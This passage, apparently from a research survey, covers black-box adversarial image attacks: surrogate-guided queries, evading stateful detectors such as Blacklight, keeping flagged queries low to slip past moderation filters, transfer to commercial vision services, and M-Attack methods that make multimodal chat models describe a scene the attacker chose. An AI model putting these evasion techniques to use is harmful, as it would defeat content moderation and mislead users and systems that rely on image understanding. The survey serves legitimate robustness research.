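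A surrogate gradient with a cosine of 0.1 would more than triple this figure. By their analysis, adding one surrogate helps on an image of this size once its cosine exceeds roughly 0.002. Liu and colleagues had found that the gradients of different ImageNet networks were almost perpendicular, but in 150,528 dimensions such a gradient can still be much better than a random direction.

The number of queries saved depended on how well the surrogate matched the target. Against ResNet-101, the search without a surrogate reached an average change of 8.98, measured as straight-line distance, after 5,000 queries. With ResNet-50 as a surrogate, it reached 7.10 after 2,000, a saving of at least 60 per cent. Against Swin, a vision transformer, the same surrogate made little difference by 10,000 queries (9.63 compared with 9.90). Using five surrogates against Swin, most of them transformers or close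 relatives, reduced the change to 12.07 after 2,000 queries. The search without a surrogate needed about 8,000 to come close to that.

Starting from a transferred input helped mainly at the beginning. On Inception-v4, Ma and colleagues reached an average change of 18.1 after 2,000 queries with a surrogate's guidance alone, and 12.2 when they also started from an input computed on the surrogate. By 8,000 queries, the transferred start was a slight disadvantage, with an average change of 5.1 with it and 4.5 without it. It therefore suits an attacker who can make only a few queries and doesn't need the smallest possible change.

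### Limits, coarser answers and duplicate detectors

The simplest countermeasure is a rate limit. Debenedetti and colleagues cite a limit of 2,400 posts a day on Twitter, now X. At that rate, the median targeted HopSkipJump attack would take one account more than five days, but RayS would finish well within a day. An attacker with several accounts can also divide the queries among them.

Owners can make a model's answers less informative by returning only the label, rounding the scores, or adding noise to them. This hinders attacks that rely on scores, and researchers continue to propose new versions. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) multiplies the scores by a factor that the attacker doesn't know, and *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) followed in October. Such defenses make attacks harder but don't rule them out, because changes that leave the top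 label alone don't affect an attack that uses only labels.

A third approach is to detect the attacker's search. Attackers send many near-duplicates, because finite differences require pairs of similar inputs and every search has to finish close to the original image. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed detecting the search from the history of queries. Blacklight made comparing queries fast enough to cover all users at once. It rounds pixel values coarsely so that tiny changes disappear, cuts the image into short overlapping runs of pixels, and computes a code for each run that is practically impossible to reverse. Fifty of these codes form the image's fingerprint. Blacklight rejects a query if more than half of the codes in its fingerprint match those of an earlier query.

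Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four image tasks. It detected every attack, usually within two to seven queries, although the Boundary Attack took 19 to 48. When it rejected flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 attempts. On CIFAR-10, the 2019 detector caught fewer than 2 per cent of the attack queries, and 78 to 100 per cent of persistent attacks succeeded. Li and colleagues preferred rejecting queries to banning accounts, since a banned attacker can open another account, and a mistaken rejection harms an innocent user less than a mistaken ban.

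Blacklight wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1 per cent of ordinary test images, but the test images had little in common with one another, whereas some services receive similar images all the time. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) tested Blacklight on 100 sequences of successive stills from fixed cameras. With its ImageNet settings, it wrongly flagged 96 of the sequences. When they tuned it to raise no false alarms, it caught only 41 of 100 attacks.

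Hooda and colleagues showed why such a detector cannot avoid this trade-off. It flags two inputs when the distance between their fingerprints is below a threshold, so raising the threshold flags more attack queries but also more innocent ones. The more widely an attacker spreads the queries, the more false alarms the owner must accept to catch the same share of the attack. Hooda and colleagues confirmed this on Blacklight and a similar detector, using up to a million images to measure false alarms.

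Attackers can respond by making their queries less alike. But answers about more distant points give less information about the boundary near the original image, so the search becomes slower or fails. In tests by Lee and colleagues, attacks adapted in this way succeeded against Blacklight on 35 and 55 per cent of ImageNet images, depending on the attack, and on none of the CIFAR-10 images. The successful attacks needed about 23,000 and 41,000 queries. Each figure comes from only 20 images.

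Lee and colleagues designed a detector that also examines the order of the answers. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, which leaves a statistical pattern in the scores, while successive camera frames show no such dependence. The detector flagged all 100 attack sequences and none of the camera sequences, and the adapted attacks failed against its similarity check within 50,000 queries.

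Neither attackers nor defenders had a settled advantage in 2026. In January, *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reported a label-only attack that evaded the Blacklight detector, which caught rival attacks 95 to 100 per cent of the time. In June, Lee and colleagues published a detector that withstood the attacks they tried, but they did not try the January attack. Detectors of this kind tend to do well against the attacks their designers anticipated, but new attacks are usually designed to evade existing detectors.

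Better surrogates pose a different problem for detectors because they leave fewer queries to compare. Li and colleagues simulated an attacker who could estimate the target's gradients perfectly and so needed only about three queries per image. Blacklight still caught 81 per cent of these attacks. The detector by Lee and colleagues examines the answers only after at least 15 similar queries. Neither detector has anything to compare if an attacker sends a single finished input.

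### Why a raw query count misleads

Most researchers rank attacks by their total number of queries, which treats every query as equally expensive. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that this is wrong for systems that look for forbidden content. A social network hardly notices another holiday photograph, but a picture that its filter flags may lead to a suspended account. They propose measuring

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

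where Q_total counts all queries, Q_flagged counts those the filter labels as bad, c₀ is the basic cost of any query, and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one. Existing attacks do badly on this measure. In tests on ImageNet, with the original label standing in for "bad", between 50 and 84 per cent of their queries would have been flagged.

Many of the flagged queries come from locating the boundary by repeated halving, since about half of those queries land on the side the filter flags. An attacker can instead start from the harmless side and advance in small steps until a query is flagged. With a thousand possible positions, halving takes about ten queries, of which about five are flagged. Advancing one position at a time may take a thousand queries, but only one is flagged. An attacker can also combine large steps with smaller ones afterward, which takes at most about 63 queries,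 with two flagged.

The researchers tested RayS and a version modified along these lines on a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures. The table gives the number of queries needed to reach a median change of 32 steps out of 255, which is noticeable but leaves the content recognisable. In the last column, each flagged query counts as 1,000 ordinary ones.

| Attack | All queries | Flagged queries | Total cost, in ordinary queries |
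|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 225 | 172 | 172,225 |
| Modified RayS | 311 | 79 | 79,311 |

The original attack makes 28 per cent fewer queries, but on this assumption it costs more than twice as much. If a platform restricted an account after seven violations, as Facebook's published policy did, the original attack would use up about 25 accounts and the modified one about 12. These account totals are an extrapolation, because the service in the test charged the same for every query. The cost ratio of between 1,000 and 10,000 is also an educated guess, which Debenedetti and colleagues based on published moderation rules.

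Avoiding flagged queries isn't always worthwhile. For attacks that limit the straight-line size of the change, the stealthiest versions needed 350 to 1,420 times as many queries in total, so they make sense only when a flagged query is far worse for the attacker than an unflagged one. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) presents attacks that weight flagged and unflagged queries by a given ratio and minimise the weighted total, rather than avoiding flagged queries at all costs. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) is more sceptical of the whole approach, arguing that even a few hundred flagged queries are plenty to alert a defender.

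Training a surrogate by querying the target also draws flags, because the attacker needs the target's labels for bad inputs as well as harmless ones. A surrogate built from public parts draws no flags during preparation, and each candidate that then fails against the target draws one. If each candidate independently had the 30 per cent chance of success assumed earlier, the attacker would collect an average of 2.3 flags before one got through, compared with 79 for the modified search.

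## How often did transferred images fool commercial image-recognition services?

Companies that sell image recognition rarely disclose which network they use or what data they trained it on, so success rates on public ImageNet models may not apply to their services. In 2016 Papernot and colleagues fooled models hosted by Amazon and Google, but had supplied the training data themselves. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, ran the first large systematic test on services that the companies had trained on their own data: Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's AWS Rekognition, Baidu Cloud and Alibaba Cloud.

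The study had two tasks, naming the object in a photograph and telling men from women. For each task, the researchers altered 200 original photographs in 180 ways each, which gave 36,000 adversarial images. Each of the 180 settings combined a surrogate, a way of training it and one of nine attack methods. Most settings used ResNets of three depths, with or without pretraining, and the rest used VGG-16 or Inception-v3. Google's service did not offer gender classification, so the researchers tested that task on the other three services.

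Mao and colleagues simulated an attacker with limited resources. They trained the surrogate models for the object task on about 500 photographs in each of ten classes. However, they set a generous limit on changes to the images, at a tenth of the brightness range, or about 25 steps out of 255. Changes of that size left some visible noise, and they described their experiments as a "stress test".

### Judging an answer that contains many labels

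A laboratory classifier picks one label from a set that the researcher knows, while a commercial service returns several labels from its own vocabulary, each with a confidence score. For a photograph of a baseball, Rekognition returned "sports" at 91.7 per cent, "sphere" at 86.7 and "baseball" at 78.9. A researcher who checked only the top label would have counted this as an error, even though the image had not been altered.

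Success is also hard to judge for targeted attacks. *LFAA* (2023) describes images designed to make Google's service return the label "rock snake". The service returned "snake", which counts as a success only if the label doesn't have to match exactly.

Mao and colleagues built a dictionary for each service by reading the labels it returned for the original photographs and choosing by hand which labels to accept for each class. They also ignored labels with confidence below 50 per cent for Google and AWS and below 10 per cent for Baidu and Alibaba, which give many labels low scores. They chose these cut-offs to discard as many doubtful labels as possible without losing much accuracy on the original photographs.

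They then computed two rates. The misclassification rate is the share of altered images for which the service returned no acceptable label for the original object. The matching rate is the share for which it returned a label for the wrong class the surrogate had chosen. If the surrogate classified an altered image of a dog as a cat and the service listed both animals, the image counted as a match but not as a misclassification.

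Some dictionaries accepted broad labels, such as "sports" for a baseball, which made it harder for an attack to succeed because it had to remove the broad label as well as the exact one. The misclassification rate also includes any image that the service would have got wrong without an attack, which makes the attacks look more effective.

### The average attack

The table gives the average rates in the object task, in per cent, over all the settings with ResNet surrogates.

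| Service | Misclassification rate | Matching rate |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2 | 10.0 |
| Baidu | 19.3 | 2.9 |
| AWS | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| Alibaba | 6.4 | 9.7 |

Making a service return a particular wrong label was harder than making it omit the correct one, except on Alibaba, where the wrong label often appeared alongside the correct one. The matching rate is only a rough measure of targeted success, because most of the nine methods don't aim for a label the attacker chose. In the other task, the services misclassified 2.8 to 8.2 per cent of the women as men, and 3.6 to 11.7 per cent of the men as women.

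Mao and colleagues advise against ranking the companies by these figures, which depend on ten classes, hand-made dictionaries and different cut-offs. The averages also reflect how often an attacker would succeed by picking a setting at random. Three of the nine methods search for the smallest change that fools the surrogate, and such changes rarely transfer, which lowers the averages.

Random noise fooled the services much more often than the average attack in the table did. The researchers raised or lowered every value by the full budget at random, and drew new noise up to 1,000 times until the surrogate made a mistake. Google misclassified 39.1 per cent of the resulting images, Baidu 36.7, Alibaba 25.4 and AWS 16.5. In the digit experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, random noise had almost no effect. The budget here was large, and the noise used all of it, while several of the nine methods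 used much less. Part of what looks like transfer at this budget may therefore be ordinary damage to the picture. *Requirements of API Documentation* (2020) cites an earlier finding that Google's labelling failed when as little as 10 per cent noise was added to an image.

### Laboratory rules that failed on the services

Demontis and colleagues found that simpler surrogates produce examples that transfer better. On the commercial services, ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers did equally well in the object task, and the simplest did better only in telling men from women. Among four VGG networks, the second deepest, VGG-16, did best, with a misclassification rate about 8 percentage points higher than the others. This doesn't quite refute the earlier result, because Demontis and colleagues measured simplicity by how much a surrogate's loss varied, and their most complex network had two layers.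 A network that small got only about 15 per cent of the test images right in the object task, so an attacker could hardly use it for that task.

An earlier comparison of 18 public networks found that examples made on VGG networks transferred widely, while those made on other designs mostly transferred only to networks in the same family. Mao and colleagues found that no design was consistently best against the commercial services.

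The advice to aim for a larger margin also failed in many cases against AWS, where Carlini and Wagner's attack did no better when set to give the wrong label a larger lead in raw score. The scale of a network's raw scores can vary without changing its answers, so the same lead means different things on different surrogates. The gap between the two highest probabilities predicted success much better.

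Surrogates pretrained on all of ImageNet were about 5 per cent more accurate than the others, but in the object task they lowered the misclassification rate by 1.8 percentage points and raised the matching rate by 2.0. Mao and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor measure of how similar a surrogate is to its target. Adversarially training the surrogate made little difference in the object task and slightly reduced success in the other task.

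Single-step attacks did transfer better than their iterative versions, as they had in the laboratory. The fast gradient sign method had a misclassification rate 7 percentage points higher than ten steps of PGD, and Wang and colleagues later saw the same pattern on public networks. Mao and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks rely too heavily on details of the surrogate. Another possible explanation is the size of the change. A single step moves almost every pixel value by the full budget, while an iterative attack may move a value up in one round and down in the next. Across the methods, the misclassification rate had a correlation of more than 0.8 with the straight-line size of the change, and the success of random noise also suggests that size matters. None of the nine methods used momentum or random image transformations such as resizing, so the result doesn't show that a single step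 beats the stronger iterative attacks that do.

The choice of service accounted for about 64 per cent of the variation in misclassification rates among the ResNet settings, and the attack method for another 24 per cent. The surrogate's depth and training accounted for almost none of it. Brau and colleagues later found that the choice of surrogate mattered most, but they compared different families of networks rather than only ResNets.

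### What a low rate means for a persistent attacker

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one in ten succeeds at AWS's average rate of 7.1 per cent is 1 − 0.929¹⁰, or about 52 per cent. At Google's 23.2 per cent, it is about 93 per cent.

Attempts on the same photograph are unlikely to be independent, because some unaltered photographs are closer to a decision boundary than others. Mao and colleagues looked separately at photographs that the surrogate misclassified in their original form. Adversarial examples made from these transferred at least as well as the rest in every comparison, and usually better.

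In an extreme case, attempts might work 71 per cent of the time on one photograph in ten and never on the other nine. The average would still be 7.1 per cent, but an attacker who made ten attempts on one randomly chosen photograph would succeed only about 10 per cent of the time, because most photographs would never work. An attacker who made one attempt on each of ten random photographs would still have a 52 per cent chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts therefore help a spammer with a large stock of pictures much more than a person who needs one particular picture to get through. The spammer can also use a surrogate to look for promising pictures offline, though attempts that share a badly chosen surrogate or method will tend to fail together.

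Failed attempts also reach the service. At a success rate of 7.1 per cent, an attacker would average 13 failures before the first success, compared with about three at 23.2 per cent.

### Later tests

Newer attacks have done far better than the 2022 averages. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (Niu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested nine methods on the labelling services of four Chinese companies. The paper's own method, GGS, combines momentum with a search of nearby points for loss peaks that are both high and flat. The table gives the percentage of images that each service labelled correctly.

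| Service | Original images | Momentum attack | GGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 81.3 | 44.8 | 15.7 |
| Tencent | 47.0 | 24.7 | 13.9 |
| Baidu | 48.5 | 29.7 | 10.9 |
| Huawei | 64.3 | 25.0 | 21.7 |

The column for original images shows that Tencent's service failed on 53 per cent of them without an attack, so GGS did not cause all of its 86.1 per cent error rate. If GGS never corrected a wrong answer, it made about 70 per cent of Tencent's correct answers wrong, and 81 per cent of Alibaba's. Newer methods were not always better, since the momentum attack, the oldest of the nine, came second on Huawei.

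Targeted attacks have improved even more. In *S4ST*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to make Google, Microsoft's Azure and Baidu return one of five chosen labels for each of 100 images. Their attack, with a budget of 16 steps, relied mainly on randomly rescaling the image. With a single ResNet-50 as surrogate, it succeeded in 55.0 per cent of attempts on Google, 66.8 on Azure and 87.0 on Baidu. With several surrogates, the rates rose to 86.0, 93.0 and 96.0 per cent.

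An attempt counted as successful if the chosen label or a listed equivalent appeared anywhere in the answer, even beside the correct label. Some equivalents were loose. On Google, for example, "snout" counted as a hippopotamus. But when the researchers applied the same rule to unaltered images on Baidu, the success rate was zero. The closest figures from 2022 are the matching rates of 10.0 per cent for Google and 2.9 per cent for Baidu, which Mao and colleagues obtained with a larger budget. Success also varied widely with the chosen label. A rival method in the same test produced "goose" on Google 68 per cent of the time, but "street sign" only 2 per cent.

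*StyLess* (2023) reports that an existing attack changed the top label on Google for 75.6 per cent of 1,000 photographs, and an improved version did so for 85.2 per cent. Changing the top label is an easier goal, since the new label could also describe the object correctly. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) describes an attack on image search with CLIP as the surrogate. By the paper's broader measure of success, the attack worked 84 per cent of the time on Baidu, about 70 per cent on the shopping sites Taobao and JD, and 53 per cent on Google. The rival attacks in the paper's comparison all transferred to a public VGG-16, but none worked on every commercial service.

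Other tests are too small to give a reliable rate. In November 2025 Zhang and colleagues used Inception-v3 to alter 60 images and sent them to Baidu's service, which recognises more than 100,000 categories. They measured how often the top label was wrong and, more strictly, how often all of the top five were. By both measures their attack did at least 5 per cent better than its rivals, but 5 per cent of 60 images is only three. *DP-TRAE* (2025) reports 92 per cent success on 50 images, also on Baidu, but its attack used some queries to refine the images. Many of the images had already fooled the service before the queries ran out.

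### Can anyone still rely on the 2022 figures?

The 2022 averages underestimate what a skilled attacker can achieve, because they include many weak settings and none of the techniques that have since improved transfer. The later figures are biased upward, because most come from researchers showing the strengths of their own method. A typical attacker's success rate is probably in between, but none of these studies measured it.

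The services have also changed. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition adds new pre-trained labels, and introduces color detection* (November 2022) announced 600 new labels and better accuracy on more than 2,000 existing ones. Google Cloud announced a new model for label detection in August 2024. Even if the new models were no more robust, the hand-made dictionaries from 2022 would still need to be checked against the new labels.

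An update to a service can stop an altered image from working. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) reports that a picture of two skiers, which other researchers had altered so that Google's service detected a dog, no longer fooled the service. A new version, made for the paper in May 2019 with the help of queries, did. *Face-Off* (2020) repeatedly tested three commercial face-recognition services and found that transfer persisted despite the passage of time and possible retraining. An attacker who stores a working image therefore risks it failing after the next update, although the same method may well produce another.

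Moving to larger models has not removed the weakness either. Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) found in *Old Tricks, New Models* that simple image changes, made without any surrogate, could get forbidden pictures past moderation services from Amazon, Google and OpenAI. OpenAI's service is built on a multimodal chat model. They counted only pictures that the service had flagged before the changes, so its existing errors could not inflate their rates.

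## How vulnerable are today's multimodal models to transferred images?

Multimodal chat models answer questions about pictures in free text, so an attacker who alters an image can aim for more than a wrong label. The model may describe a different scene, then answer further questions or act on that description. Early attempts on commercial models mostly failed. But by October 2026, images prepared entirely on public models led six commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, to describe roughly what the attacker wanted more than half the time. That result depends on a fairly large perturbation budget and a lenient test of success.

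### From pixels to features

*Grounding-Driven Attack* describes a typical multimodal model as having three parts. An image encoder divides the picture into a grid of small patches and computes a list of numbers, called features, for each patch, usually with one more list for the whole picture. A projector converts these lists into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model writes an answer from the converted features and the user's question. In this design the language model never receives the pixels, so if a picture of a dog produces the features of a cake, the model is unlikely to mention a dog.

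Attackers use public encoders as surrogates, most often CLIP. CLIP's training on captioned pictures brings each picture's features close to those of its caption. This favours features that reflect what a picture shows over details that no caption would mention. A commercial model needs similar information to answer questions about a picture, whatever its encoder. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) bases its attack on the premise that models trained on different data and by different methods must all identify the main objects in a picture.

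The attacker chooses a reference picture, z, which shows what the target model should report. They then alter the original image x so that its features move towards those of z:

maximise cos(f(x + r), f(z)), with every entry of r between −ε and ε.

Here f is the surrogate encoder, and a higher cosine means more similar features. Suppose the encoder produced only two features, and a photograph of a dog had the values (1, 0) and a photograph of a cake had (0, 1). Their similarity would be 0. A change that moved the dog photograph's features to (0.6, 0.8) would raise its similarity to the cake photograph to 0.8, although a person would still see a dog.

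An attacker can use a picture as the target instead of a label or a sentence. AttackVLM, a 2023 attack, worked better when it matched an image's features to those of another picture than to those of a written description.

Transfer can still fail because models rely on different parts of a picture. *Grounding-Driven Attack* compared the most important fifth of the image patches for one version of CLIP with those for LLaVA, an open multimodal model. Of all the patches in either group, only 11 per cent were in both, about as many as if the groups had been chosen at random.

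### From Bard to M-Attack

Bard, the Google chatbot that later became Gemini, was an early commercial target. In 2023 an attack called SSA-CWA succeeded against it on 22 per cent of images, and Bard rejected 5 per cent. Li and colleagues later used the same attack to try to make newer models describe a chosen reference picture. It succeeded on 9 per cent of images with GPT-4o, 5 per cent with Claude 3.5 and 4 per cent with Gemini 2.0.

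When these attacks failed, the changes to the images resembled evenly spread noise without recognisable detail, and the models often gave vague answers containing words such as "blurry" or "abstract". Such answers made up 75 per cent of SSA-CWA's failures on Gemini 2.0 and 21 per cent on GPT-4o. The altered images had often changed the model's description without bringing it closer to the reference picture.

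M-Attack appeared in March 2025. In each round, it cuts a random piece out of the altered image, enlarges it to full size and moves its features towards those of the reference picture or a piece of that picture. The pieces overlap but keep changing, so the attack can't rely on one exact arrangement of the whole image. Details of the reference picture gradually build up in the altered image, especially near the centre, which most of the pieces include. M-Attack also averages over three versions of CLIP.

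Without cropping, the altered images matched the reference pictures more closely on the surrogates but fooled the commercial models least often. Cropping may also help when models rely on different patches, since it spreads the reference picture's content over more of the image.

In a test on 100 images, with each pixel value changed by at most 16 on a 255-point scale, M-Attack succeeded on 95 per cent of images with GPT-4o, 78 per cent with Gemini 2.0 and 29 per cent with Claude 3.5. AnyAttack, the best earlier method in the comparison, reached 42, 48 and 23 per cent. These results show that a description chosen by the attacker can transfer to a model whose encoder the attacker has never seen, although Gupta and colleagues had argued that altered images may fail to transfer because they act on a model's private representations.

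The low rate on Claude could reflect either robustness or a poor choice of surrogates. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, tried an improved version of the attack with four pairs of surrogates. Its success rate on Claude 3.7 ranged from 5 to 70 per cent, depending on the pair. The pair that worked best on Claude 3.7 was the worst of the four on both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5. A test with only one of the weaker pairs would have made Claude 3.7 look nearly immune.

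### M-Attack-V2

M-Attack-V2 addresses a flaw in the original attack. Zhao and colleagues found that two pieces cut from almost the same part of an image gave nearly perpendicular gradients, although they should call for almost the same change. Most versions of CLIP are vision transformers with a fixed grid of patches, so shifting a piece by a few pixels changes the contents of every patch, and therefore the gradient. ResNet-50, which has no such grid, gave much more consistent gradients.

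M-Attack-V2 therefore averages the gradients from several pieces before it changes the image. Suppose that each gradient consists of a direction common to all the pieces plus an error with variance σ². The average of K gradients then has a variance of at most

σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) · ρ · σ²,

where ρ is the average correlation between the errors. With five pieces and uncorrelated errors, the variance falls to 20 per cent of σ². With a correlation of 0.1, it falls only to 28 per cent, because averaging cannot remove errors that the pieces share. In practice, the cosine between gradients in successive rounds rose from almost zero to about 0.2.

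The original attack also cropped the reference picture heavily, so its target changed from round to round. One crop might show the main object and the next only background. M-Attack-V2 crops the reference picture lightly and adds a few pictures with similar content as extra targets. It also carries gradients forward with momentum. Its surrogates are four versions of CLIP with a range of patch sizes, because examples transferred worst between encoders with different patch sizes.

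In one test on GPT-6 Astra, the full attack succeeded on 68 per cent of images. Removing gradient averaging lowered the rate to 57 per cent, and also removing the extra reference pictures lowered it to 49 per cent. Removing momentum made little difference.

The next table gives the main results, in per cent, from the October 2026 version of the paper, with a budget of 16. Each test pair consists of an original image and a reference image. The first three result columns use 100 pairs, and the last uses 1,000.

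| Model | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | M-Attack-V2, more varied surrogates | M-Attack-V2, 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40 | 60 | 73 | 53 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40 | 61 | 75 | 52 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24 | 76 | 83 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85 | 97 | 99 | not tested |
| Grok 4.7 | 95 | 98 | 99 | 97 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88 | 95 | 99 | 88 |

A success rate near 60 per cent measured on 100 pairs has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. In repeated tests in the same paper, at the same budget, the attack's success rate was 60 per cent in one test and 68 in another against GPT-6 Astra, and ranged from 58 to 76 against GPT-6 Luna. With 1,000 pairs the margin shrinks to about three points, so the 53 per cent measured in that larger test is a better estimate for GPT-6 Astra than 60. The larger test did not change the ranking of the attacks, since no earlier method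 exceeded 36 per cent on any of the three GPT-6 models.

The more varied set of surrogates combines the four versions of CLIP with InternVL3-1B, a small open multimodal model, and DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions. Adding these two models raised success on the three GPT-6 models by 7 to 14 percentage points. But the surrogates alone don't account for the result. MPCAttack, a rival method that also combines versions of CLIP with these two models, reached only 48 per cent on GPT-6 Astra and 38 per cent on GPT-6.1 Sol.

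Newer models are not consistently harder to fool. M-Attack succeeded on 98 per cent of images with GPT-5 but 40 per cent with GPT-6 Astra. With Claude models, its success rate rose from 37 per cent for Claude 3.7 to 85 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Different models scored the older and newer results, but that is unlikely to explain such large changes. The GPT-6 models may be more robust, or their encoders may have less in common with CLIP. The gain from adding surrogates unlike CLIP suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right.

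### The size of the change

A smaller budget weakens the attack considerably. The table gives M-Attack-V2's success in per cent, from a separate test that did not include Claude.

| Budget (steps out of 255) | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | Grok 4.7 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 | 20 | 19 | 57 | 20 |
| 8 | 44 | 51 | 49 | 98 | 69 |
| 16 | 68 | 64 | 58 | 100 | 94 |

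At a budget of 4, the attack fails on at least four images in five for every model except Grok 4.7. An attacker who wants reliable results has to make larger changes, which people are more likely to notice. Zhao and colleagues showed volunteers 50 images, half altered, and asked them to sort the altered from the clean. At a budget of 16, the volunteers identified 42 per cent of the altered images and wrongly flagged about 2 per cent of the clean ones. At a budget of 8, they identified 27 per cent and wrongly flagged about 7 per cent. Unlike an ordinary user, who would have no warning, the volunteers knew to look for alterations.

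The attack also works on images unlike everyday photographs. On chest X-rays, it succeeded 97 per cent of the time against GPT-4o, 95 per cent against Gemini 2.5 and 83 per cent against Claude 3.7. Because the reference pictures were the same as in the main tests, the models described something other than an X-ray rather than giving a false diagnosis, and a doctor would spot that at once. The experiment did not attempt the more dangerous attack, which would change one finding and leave the rest of the X-ray's description intact.

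### How the measure changes the answer

All these rates depend on a rule for judging free text. In both M-Attack papers, the commercial model describes the altered image and the reference image separately. Another language model then scores the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.3 counts as a success.

A pass mark of 0.3 is a low bar. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) published their judge's scoring scale in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*. A score between 0.3 and 0.5 means that two texts share a general theme but describe different things. Only from 0.5 upwards do they have the same subject, and from 0.8 they are closely related descriptions of it. If the reference picture showed a child eating cake, an answer about guests at a party might pass at 0.3 but should fail at 0.5. The judge was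 also told not to mark a text down for extra information unless it contradicted the other text, so an answer that mentioned the original object as well as the new one could still score highly.

The May 2026 paper used 1,000 pairs and a threshold of 0.5, then repeated the count with stricter thresholds. The table gives the results on GPT-5.4 as percentages, again with a budget of 16. The M-Attack-V2 figures are for a version older than the October one.

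| Similarity required | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | PRAF-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.0 | 36.9 | 60.8 |
| 0.6 | 9.8 | 19.7 | 40.8 |
| 0.7 | 6.5 | 13.7 | 31.8 |
| 0.8 | 2.1 | 5.5 | 17.7 |

On GPT-4o, M-Attack's success rate falls by more than nine-tenths when the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Wang and colleagues measured 68.1 per cent at 0.5, 22.4 per cent at 0.8 and 6.4 per cent at 0.9. The threshold explains that fall, but it may not explain the whole gap between 68.1 per cent and the 95 per cent reported in the original paper, because the two studies used different reference pictures.

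PRAF-Attack, the paper's own method, holds up better under strict thresholds. It first matches a coarse version of the reference picture and adds detail later. It also matches features from the surrogates' intermediate layers as well as the last one. In a test with 100 pairs, removing the intermediate layers cut its success rate on GPT-5.4 from 69 to 36 per cent. Intermediate layers had also given the best transfer between ordinary image classifiers.

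Li and colleagues proposed a second measure that relies less on a judge's assessment of similarity. People list keywords for each reference picture, such as "kid, eating, cake", and a language model checks how many of them the answer matches. In the October 2026 tests on GPT-6 Astra, M-Attack-V2 met the loosest standard, at least one matching keyword, on 69 per cent of pairs. It met the middle standard, about half the keywords, on 50 per cent and matched every keyword on 20 per cent. Even on Claude Sonnet 5.5, where the judge rated 97 per cent of attacks successful, only 48 per cent matched every keyword.

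The loosest keyword standard also overstates success. AttackVLM's success rate on GPT-6 Astra was at most 2 per cent according to the judge, but it matched at least one keyword on 13 or 14 per cent of pairs. Some keywords presumably fit both the original image and the reference picture, so part of the 69 per cent for M-Attack-V2 may be coincidence.

The strict figures apply to an attacker who needs the model to report a specific false scene. An attacker who only wants the real content to go unreported has an easier task, because any wrong description will do. *Grounding-Driven Attack* tests an untargeted attack, which pushes an image's features away from the original instead of towards a reference picture. It reports that, with a budget of only 8, the attack changed GPT-5.4's description enough to count as a success for 81.7 per cent of images.

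Most of these tests also asked for one short description. Wang and colleagues, for example, limited the answer to 20 words. A short answer has room for only the main subject, so it may omit traces of the original image that a longer answer or a follow-up question would reveal.

### Why better reasoning did not remove the error

Many recent models reason in writing before they answer, but this made little difference to the attack's success in the 2025 tests. M-Attack succeeded on 94 per cent of images with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and 95 per cent with GPT-4o. On Claude 3.7 it succeeded on 35 per cent with extended reasoning and 37 per cent without. Li and colleagues suggest that the reasoning takes place only in text, while the models in each pair probably have similar image encoders. If the encoder's features already describe the wrong scene, the model reasons from that false description.

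OpenAI's later model o3 can also inspect an image while reasoning, for instance by zooming in. M-Attack-V2 still succeeded on 98 per cent of images and matched every keyword on 23 per cent. o3's output sometimes mentioned odd-looking areas. In one case, o3 described the centre of the picture as uncertain and zoomed in, but its final answer remained close to the reference picture.

The attack's design may explain why zooming in didn't help. M-Attack-V2 moves the features of many enlarged pieces of the image towards those of the reference picture, so a closer view of one region contains the same altered pixels and is likely to carry the same false content.

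More reasoning did not reliably protect GPT-5 either. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 100 per cent of images at low reasoning effort, 96 per cent at medium and 99 per cent at high. Zhao and colleagues ran the GPT-6 models only at low effort, so their results do not show whether more reasoning would protect those models.

### Agents that act on images

A false description can do more harm when software acts on it, but an attack that replaces everything a picture appears to show may not lead to any action. *ADVEDM* (2025) studied systems in which a multimodal model plans the movements of a car or a robot arm. Each system is instructed to do a particular task, such as driving along a road. An altered image that appears to show something unrelated conflicts with those instructions, and the system tends to return an error or another unusable answer.

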